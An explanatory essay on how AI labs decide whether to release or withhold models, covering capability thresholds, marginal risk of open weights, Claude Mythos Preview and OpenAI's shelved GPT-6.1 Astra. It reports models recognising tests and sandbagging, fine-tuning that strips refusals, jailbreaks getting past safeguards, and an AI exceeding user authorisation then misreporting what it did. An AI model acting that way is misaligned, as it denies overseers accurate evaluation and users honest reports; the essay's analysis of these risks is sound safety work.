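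The model may also recognise that it is being tested, and might then behave better than usual or hide an ability (sandbagging). Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as Mowshowitz quotes it in *Claude Opus 4.6*, acknowledged that the model could often distinguish evaluations from real use, even when it did not mention this in its reasoning. Mowshowitz did not think this was distorting the results much yet, but predicted that later models would get better at recognising tests and talk about it less. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

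Under OpenAI's framework, testers can respond to sandbagging by finding a method that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model could do. The upper limit is an estimate, so a lab that uses one is again relying on its own judgement rather than a measurement.

Even a perfect test describes only one version of a model in one setting. Developers connect released models to new tools, and customers fine-tune them. OpenAI therefore requires a new assessment when a change such as adding fine-tuning or releasing the weights makes its earlier report outdated. Google DeepMind retests later versions only if they have gained enough ability to undermine its earlier reasoning.

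A model's safeguards can change without any announcement. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio's BioTIER test uses 542 prompts written by experts to measure how often a model refuses hazardous questions and how often it answers harmless ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that most models changed little between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%, which made it more useful to biologists. A system card describes a model's refusals on the day of release, so it can be quite inaccurate a few months later.

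A test before release can also come too late, because a lab's own staff use a model for weeks or months before customers do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company slowed down because of early evidence about its unreleased model Astra and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also began monitoring more of its training and testing, and estimated that this would add roughly 20% to the computing costs of the monitored work.

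In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the update was still only a plan in August 2026, although OpenAI already suspected that Astra had reached that level. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

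OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring developers to document their safety reasoning before they continue any training run of this kind on a leading model. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days if it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than any model it has already analysed publicly. A rule that covered only release would miss these dangers, which can arise without outside users.

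### Whether a threshold is a forecast

Capability thresholds also depend on prediction, because before a lab can test for a dangerous ability, someone has to predict which ability leads to which harm. Critics could object that OpenAI was guessing when it made its 2019 decision on GPT-2, and the same objection applies to thresholds. Google DeepMind derives its critical levels from "the main foreseeable paths" by which a model could cause severe harm. OpenAI tracks an area only if it can identify a plausible route to severe harm, and writes that some safeguards may be needed against "harms that have never been realized".

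The procedure also requires other forecasts. To set the margin for error, labs must estimate how fast models will improve before the next test. To decide whether to release a model with safeguards, they must estimate how many people will get past the safeguards and what those people will do.

A capability threshold still rests on a forecast, but a narrower one than OpenAI made in 2019, when it predicted what spammers and propagandists would do with GPT-2. A biological threshold assumes that an attack would become more likely if beginners could get a certain kind of help. The lab can test whether a model can give that help. If the model clearly can't, the lab can release it even if its staff disagree about how many terrorists there are.

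Researchers can also test part of the conditional claim. A lab that treats high scores on virology questions as a warning sign assumes that people can turn good answers into laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested something close to that assumption and found little support for it among beginners using models from mid-2025.

The prediction that more people with the skill would mean more attacks is much harder to check. Nobody can run an experiment on it, and waiting for evidence would mean waiting for the attacks that the thresholds are meant to prevent. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports a case from September 2026 in which Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could, in its view, have supported weapons development. The case is some evidence that the danger is real, although possible support for weapons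 development is much weaker evidence than an actual weapon would be. It also involved scientists, while the lower thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI concern people with only basic training.

Like OpenAI's early defences for GPT-3, thresholds are weakest against harms that nobody has listed. A lab with thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and AI research will test those areas closely and may miss dangers in others. Because thresholds are set for severe harms, they also leave out harms that are individually small but common, including most fraud. For those, labs still depend on monitoring what users do.

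The wording of the thresholds also leaves a lot to judgement. Anthropic's lower threshold depends on whether a model can "significantly" help, and OpenAI's on whether the help is "meaningful". Two experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

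A company could reduce this freedom by specifying in advance exactly which test results would count as crossing a threshold. Anthropic's first policy relied on evaluations chosen beforehand, but the company dropped this approach in 2024, saying that its best tests changed too often and that fixed tests might miss new risks or raise false alarms. It now requires an argument that the model is safe enough. There is a good technical reason for the change, because fixed tests do go out of date quickly. But anyone can see whether a model has passed a fixed test, whereas the company that wants to release the model also judges its own safety argument.

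## Marginal risk and the release of open weights

A lab that hosts its model can strengthen the safeguards when the model crosses a capability threshold, but it gives up most of that control if it publishes the weights. Arguments about open-weight models therefore often focus on the marginal risk of a release.

### The same model in two different years

Marginal risk is the expected harm if a developer releases a model minus the expected harm if it does not, given everything else people can already use. In symbols:

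M = E[H | release, A] − E[H | no release, A]

H is the harm over some period, and E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. A is everything else that affects the harm, including search engines, rival models and existing defences.

Suppose a model helps criminals break into hospital computers. To use invented numbers, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, and each success costs $1 million. With existing tools, 1% of attempts succeed, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. With the new model, 4% would succeed and the expected harm would be $40 million, so releasing it would add $30 million a year.

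A year later, another company has published a model with which 3.9% of attempts succeed. Hospitals are now much worse off, with an expected harm of $39 million even if the first developer keeps its model private. Releasing the first model would add only $1 million, although it is as capable as it was before.

XBOW, which makes software for automated penetration testing, described a real case of this kind in 2026. According to Aspen Digital, XBOW thought GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was not a second Mythos but would have counted as one six months earlier.

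### A framework for measuring it

OpenAI reasoned informally about marginal risk in 2019, when it compared the full GPT-2 with the smaller version already online. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), a Stanford policy brief of December 2023 urged people to judge open models by their marginal risk. Two months later, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out six steps for assessing it and applied them to two kinds of misuse.

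| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who poses it | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of acquaintances and celebrities |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images of women |
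| 3. Describe the defences without open models | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and the same search tools | Websites can take images down, but the software has spread widely |
| 4. Show the marginal risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with an open model | Users can tune a model to depict one person and share it with non-experts; there are real victims |
| 5. Ask how easily people can defend against it | Defenders can use language models too | The models run on a phone or laptop, so restricting them is not feasible, but sites can act against specially tuned versions |
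| 6. State the assumptions and uncertainties | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and use them | Models already released will stay in circulation |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for software flaws and considerable for the images.

They then checked seven earlier studies, each on a different misuse, and found that only the one on computer-generated child abuse images covered all six steps. The study of spear phishing did not analyse whether a model's emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems. The study of disinformation showed that models make text cheaper to produce, but left out the cost of distributing it, which is probably larger. The study of biological weapons did not compare a model's answers with what is on the internet. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which they examined for cybersecurity,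 gave no evidence that open models had contributed to any incident.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that an incomplete study does not show that the risk is small. Whichever side has to produce the missing evidence is at a disadvantage. Some of the 25 authors worked for Meta, Hugging Face or EleutherAI, which publish or distribute open models, so they had an interest in putting that burden on critics of open release. Still, the omissions the paper listed were real, and its framework also led to an unfavourable verdict on image generators.

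They also stated that the framework has no way to weigh a release's risks against its benefits and covers only misuses that somebody has already thought of.

Their verdict on software flaws has not held up well. *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, summarises an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The model studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Researchers rather than criminals ran the test, but its result undermines the assumption in the sixth step that defenders would keep the better tools. The 2024 verdict may have been correct when Kapoor and colleagues reached it, but an estimate of marginal risk stops being reliable once the models and defences it describes change.

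### LLaMA, a restricted release that leaked

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. Within days someone put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would nevertheless continue its open research practices, and the company later released Llama 2 openly.

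In June the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, accusing the company of apparently failing to conduct "any meaningful risk assessment" (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023, from Hawley's office). They acknowledged that open models help researchers find faults and keep a few companies from dominating the field. But they objected that LLaMA would write a note pretending to be from someone's son and asking for money to get out of trouble, which ChatGPT refused to do.

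That comparison is weak evidence of marginal risk, because a fraudster can write such a note without help. A model is more helpful to someone who wants thousands of notes, each adapted to its victim. For that use, the difference between the two models mattered, because OpenAI could close a spammer's account and Meta could not.

Meta should have judged the restricted release almost as if it were publishing the weights. If a restricted file has a 90% chance of leaking, releasing it carries about 90% of the expected harm of a public release, minus whatever harm the delay prevents. After the leak, officially publishing the same file would have added very little risk, because the baseline for Meta and everyone else was now that the weights were already available.

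### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in two sizes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two questions that the company asked about the larger one before release:

1. Could an attacker fine-tune the model until it reached the "High" level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
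2. Would the release significantly advance what open models could do in biology?

The first question is about absolute risk, because its answer does not depend on what other developers have published. The second is about marginal risk.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as harmful as they could make it. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch. First they rewarded gpt-oss for complying with dangerous requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed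 program to find hidden text.

They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. In biology, they also compared it with open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi) and Alibaba (maker of Qwen).

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten know-how about biological threats | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
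| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Significantly above the others |
| Four biology tests by SecureBio, on average | About equal | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web search |
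| Professional-level capture the flag | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both at 0% without hints | Not compared |

The long-answer test shows why Wallace and colleagues also tested a fine-tuned version of the model they planned to release. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than human experts. Fine-tuning hardly helped with hacking, partly because the original model had never refused those tasks. It mostly failed them for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon.

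OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase what open models could do in biology, but called the marginal risk small. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

How much marginal risk gpt-oss adds over other open models depends on which versions one compares. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the best open model at biology, but Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the rival models, though an attacker could. This comparison therefore probably overstates the marginal risk, and it is reassuring that the gap was still small. When they compared gpt-oss as released, without web search, with the rivals, another open model already scored about as well on most tests.

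They may also have underestimated the danger. Their training data was fairly small and included no real, undiscovered software flaws, and the model had only simple tools. A richer attacker, or one working a year later with better methods, might get more out of the same weights. Equality with o3 is not quite reassuring either, because OpenAI can monitor how people use o3 and withdraw it, which it can't do with released weights.

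Success rates on tests also leave out the price of running a model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compares DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model of similar ability on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, the open model cost $0.28 per task and the closed one $12.50. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with the open model.

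### Small additions and rising baselines

Suppose ten developers in the invented hospital example each release a model slightly better than the last, each raising the success rate by 0.3 percentage points. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds only $3 million a year. Together, the ten releases raise the success rate from 1% to 4% and add $30 million a year, as much as the single release that looked dangerous. Because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, no developer has to justify the whole increase.

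Wallace and colleagues raised this objection to their own method, warning that a series of open releases could bring the field to High or Critical levels without any single large step. They advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

Open models advanced in much this way during 2026. On AISI's simulated attacks, GLM-5.2, released in June, got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. In July, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at hacking but well short of the leading closed models. GLM-5.3 followed in August, and Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matches a leading closed model from June 2026 on three new simulated networks. Between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, open models made roughly seven months of closed-lab progress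 in under five months, although AISI used different tests for the two comparisons.

The best reply is that marginal risk is still the right measure of what one decision changes. In the second year of the hospital example, a developer that withholds its model prevents $1 million of the $40 million in harm and denies the model to every honest user. But if a near-equal model is already available, honest users can download that one, so a developer that counts only the marginal risk of its release should also count only the marginal benefit.

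A developer can also limit the problem by setting an absolute ceiling, as OpenAI did with its first question about gpt-oss. A model that crosses the ceiling stays private, however small the step. The fixed reference points in company frameworks, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, serve the same purpose. But a ceiling becomes hard to defend once somebody else has published a model above it, because keeping a similar model private then does little good. The developer then has to argue from marginal risk again.

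Developers can also use a rival's expected release as an excuse to publish. If two companies each hold a model that would add $30 million of harm, and each assumes that the other is about to publish, both will calculate a marginal risk near zero and both may publish. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe refused to count such expected releases. A stricter rule would let a developer count only models that people can already download. That would prevent the excuse, because the first company to publish would have to count the full $30 million. It would not help with the ten small steps, because every rival model in that baseline is already available.

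A developer cannot solve that problem with a rule that binds only itself, because the harm comes from the series of releases. Governments could set a common limit, but the developers of the strongest open models are Chinese, so an American limit alone would leave those models available. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington debated a ban on open weights in summer 2026 and decided against it.

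### How far open models trail

A lab that keeps a leading model private can expect open models to catch up, and the delay affects how much harm the lab can prevent. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that, as of 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a general score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures are close to the four-month average Epoch AI calculated in May.

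Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates the lag at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. One possible reason is that developers cannot tune their models to questions they have never seen.

In July, AISI estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* a lag of 6 to 7 months on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. AISI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that the gap has broadly held since July. On public tests, the best open models of late 2026 are about three months behind in general ability and perhaps five to seven months behind in hacking.

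In the hospital example, if an equally good open model will appear in five months, withholding the new one prevents about five-twelfths of the $30 million in harm, or $12.5 million. It prevents more if the hospitals use the time to repair their systems. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 partly to give defenders a head start. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for the company in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the head start was over, because GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. In their tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's index still put GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview, at 160 points against 165, but by either account the restriction gave defenders months.

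An article in Lawfare calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to focus on securing computer systems. The lag supports securing systems more than it supports abandoning attempts to restrict models. Securing systems takes time, so a few extra months help if people use them, especially where repairs are quick, as with software patches. New defences against a biological weapon could take years, so withholding a model for five months would mainly postpone that danger. These figures also don't show how long the postponement would be, since AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities.

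Labs should not assume the lag is fixed. Raschka measured it from the public release of closed models, so a lab that keeps a model entirely private may have longer than three months. The lag also depends on when a few companies choose to publish their weights. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Z.ai and Moonshot AI had waited six months, the closed labs' precautions would have protected people for much longer.

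## Models held back in 2026 on the strength of tests

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but let only selected organisations use it. It published a system card of more than 240 pages, its first for a model that it was not putting on general sale. People immediately compared the decision to limit access with OpenAI's decision on GPT-2, but Anthropic had much more evidence than OpenAI had.

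### What Anthropic found

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes its hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. Anthropic's staff began using an early version widely on 24 February. Within weeks, the company had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it.

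A flaw becomes dangerous when someone writes an exploit, a program that uses it to break in. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, in which Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. This comparison is better evidence of a jump in ability than the number of flaws found, which depends partly on how hard Anthropic looked.

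Outsiders could check little of this at the time. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic could not safely describe them. For many, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Anyone who later receives the document can recompute the code to confirm that the text has not changed. A matching hash can prove that Anthropic had written the document by April, but not that the flaw was serious.

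The programmer Simon Willison checked one claim by finding the OpenBSD repair in OpenBSD's public records, as he describes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). The repair was dated 25 March, and the code around it was up to 27 years old.

### Project Glasswing, and a decision outside the policy

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

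The programme worked like responsible disclosure, since most participants could repair the software they were testing. Anthropic promised to reveal the details of each flaw once it was fixed, and to report on the programme within 90 days. It said it would release the model only after it had developed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it set no release date. It planned to try out the safeguards on a weaker model.

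Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its decision to hold back Mythos Preview did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy has no threshold for hacking, and the company judged that catastrophic risk, as the policy defines it, remained low. The company's leaders decided to hold the model back after seeing the test results.

The company based this decision on the model's present capability, but not on a threshold set in advance. The decision is partly reassuring, because the company responded to a danger that its policy did not list. But the company could also release the model at its own discretion, and outsiders had no written level of hacking ability by which to judge either choice.

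The system card also describes some weaknesses in the testing. Mythos Preview did so well on many of the tests with objective scores that those tests could no longer measure its capabilities, and the company relied more on staff opinions and trends. Late in the process, Anthropic discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

### What the British testers found

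In the AI Security Institute's own tests, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025 (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*).

Each of those challenges tests one skill, while a real attack requires many steps in a row. The institute had therefore built a simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, from first looking around to taking full control, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial site, where it got stuck in the office systems before reaching the industrial ones.

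The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. Nobody was defending them, they lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

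### The sceptics

Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the test was like a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. He thought Mythos was "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world.

Martin is right that the simulation cannot show how the model would do against a good defence. But attackers choose their targets, and many hospitals, schools and small companies are poorly defended. The flaws Anthropic found partly make up for the simulation's weakness, because browsers and OpenBSD are among the most carefully checked software. Neither the simulation nor the flaws show that the model could carry out a whole attack while a security team was watching for it.

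Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else" and said that many professors of cybersecurity saw the model as roughly what they had expected. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. These trends made a large improvement predictable, but Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well above even the faster one.

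Swire said that security companies, and security executives at other firms, have good reason to stress the worst case. Martin remarked that organisations rarely lose money "by predicting calamity". In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus also thought the danger was probably smaller than claimed. He cited the AI and security expert Heidy Khlaaf for this view, but acknowledged that he had not been able to try the model.

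InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* describes a Reddit discussion in which people recalled GPT-2 and asked whether this was marketing again. In another discussion, someone suggested that Mythos might be very expensive to run and good at little besides finding flaws.

In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class as Mythos Preview that led nearly all of the company's benchmarks, so these models are also good at work other than security. The point about expense is more plausible. Anthropic charged Glasswing partners $25 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) that they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 for every million that it wrote, and the June model cost less than half as much. The cost of running the preview may have made it easier to withhold, but it does not explain why Anthropic told paying partners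 to use the model only for security.

80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) argues against the charge that withholding the model was marketing, saying that Anthropic was losing billions in revenue by not releasing it. The point is reasonable, but a company can lose sales this year and still gain from a reputation for having the most powerful model. Willison's reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. He agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement, but pointed to people outside Anthropic who had noticed the same change.

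Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, had said that AI-written security reports used to be obviously wrong but had suddenly become good about a month earlier. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Their experience makes Anthropic's claim about how good Mythos Preview was much more plausible, but it does not prove the claim, because both men were describing AI tools in general.

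### How access changed between April and November

| Date in 2026 | What the public could use | What selected organisations could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | No model of this class | Mythos Preview, for about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | No model of this class | Mythos Preview, with about 150 more organisations invited from over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Fable 5, with safeguards | Mythos 5, the same model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted |
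| 12 June | Fable 5 suspended | Mythos 5 suspended |
| 26 June | Fable 5 still suspended | Mythos 5 approved for a set of American organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 restored | Mythos 5 for those organisations, with others to follow |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
| 6 October | Fable 5.1 | Three levels of access for security teams that apply and qualify, with Glasswing members moved to the highest |
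| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2, for approved applicants in security or biomedical research |

Anthropic's announcements of 2 and 9 June are hard to reconcile. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), the company wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. A week later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and said its safeguards were now robust enough.

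Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for longer than the seven days between the two announcements. It had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch, and outside testers had been attacking them for weeks. The last results may have persuaded the company during those seven days, or the first announcement may have been out of date when it was published. Either way, readers could not have told from the 2 June post how close the release was.

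The safeguards had done well in tests. When testers did not try to evade them, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who could get round the safeguards, and more than 1,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak, though the AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short period of testing. So when Anthropic declared its condition met in June, it meant that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. The company expected that somebody eventually would.

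Three days after the launch, the US government ordered access to Fable 5 suspended. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the suspected jailbreak only verbally. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything.

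*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. After the suspension, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models so they could test the models and the safeguards before broad release. Anthropic also reported that researchers at a US government testing centre found the safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the repair.

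### Whether the release contradicted the decision to withhold

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic went from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to a public release in under three months. The nine-week gap could be read as a sign that the model had never been very dangerous.

But the public did not get the hacking ability that Anthropic had withheld. According to the system card for the June models, Mythos 5 is only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Fable 5 sends flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8, so it performs only about as well as that older model on such work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement in November, when organisations still had to apply for the version with fewer restrictions.

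The release therefore mostly followed the April decision. Anthropic had written then that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had suitable safeguards, and it required people to apply for access to the dangerous abilities. *Behold Mythos!* likewise treats Fable as a public version of the model with unprecedented limits on what users can do.

Anthropic's role in the decision is a better reason for doubt than the speed of the change. It wrote the condition, developed the safeguards, decided that they met the condition, and earned money from the result. It never specified a pass mark, such as how many hours of expert attack the safeguards had to survive, so nobody can say whether the standard it applied in June was the one it had in mind in April.

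Showing that the April decision was mistaken would require evidence that unrestricted access would have done little harm. The open-weight model GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview's hacking ability in August, offers a rough test. If criminals do little with it, the sceptics will look more credible. But by August the Glasswing partners had been looking for flaws for four months, so little misuse in the autumn could also mean that their head start had worked.

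How well it worked depends on how many of the flaws are fixed, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that a company knows about but hasn't repaired. The first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, but Anthropic wrote that checking and fixing them had become the bottleneck.

Anthropic was right to expect competition. On 2 June it predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. By November, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 on some tests, which strengthens the case for making the restriction temporary rather than permanent.

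### Mythos Preview and GPT-2 compared

| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed harm | Fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing | More frequent and more destructive cyberattacks, which could seriously damage economies, public safety and national security |
| Evidence on the day | Samples of text chosen by staff, and scores on language tests | Flaws that developers had confirmed and repaired, working exploits, and a comparison with the previous model on the same test |
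| Outside testing | Mostly after the announcement, by four research partners | Government bodies and other outside groups tested the model for the system card |
| Who got access | Everyone got the smallest model; partners got the larger ones | About 50 organisations, for security work only |
| Condition for release | None at first, only a promise to discuss the decision again in six months | Safeguards able to block the most dangerous outputs, with no date |
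| What the public finally got | The same model without restrictions, after almost nine months | A model of similar ability after nine weeks, with its hacking skills blocked |

The two cases differ most in their evidence. OpenAI had to guess whether the text that alarmed its staff would deceive anyone, while Anthropic had programs that broke into real software. Anyone could confirm that the OpenBSD flaw existed by looking up the repair.

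The two cases differ less in the claimed harm, which was a forecast both times. Criminals did not have Mythos Preview, so nobody had used it to commit a crime. But Anthropic needed to assume less about attackers. Criminals and governments already break into computers (Anthropic estimated that cybercrime costs perhaps $500 billion a year), so Anthropic only had to predict that they would use a better tool to do it. OpenAI had to predict that propagandists would want long machine-written articles and that readers would believe them.

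Each company chose who could examine its model. In 2019 this kept out some people working on defences, and in 2026 it kept out critics such as Marcus. The AI Security Institute's report is valuable partly because a government body ran the tests and published the limits of its results.

Withholding Mythos Preview was also more likely to do some good than withholding GPT-2. Two students could copy GPT-2 for about $50,000, and no software patch could stop fake news. Only a few well-funded companies could build a rival to Mythos Preview within months, and software developers could use those months to repair specific flaws.

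Jack Clark, who handled OpenAI's communications about GPT-2, later co-founded Anthropic and became its Head of Public Benefit in March 2026. According to The Decoder, he wrote in his newsletter the day before the Glasswing announcement that AI that is good at finding flaws for defenders "can easily be repurposed for offensive purposes". In 2024 he had criticised OpenAI for warning about GPT-2 without running enough experiments. By that standard, Anthropic's case was much better prepared than OpenAI's.

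### GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that misbehaved in tests

OpenAI held back a model in September 2026 because of how the model itself behaved. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

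OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One measured whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

Suppose someone asks a model to tidy one folder. A model with the first fault might also open the person's email to work out which files matter. If it also had the second fault, it might then report that it had touched only the folder. The two faults are worse together than either alone, because the person would not know that anything needed fixing.

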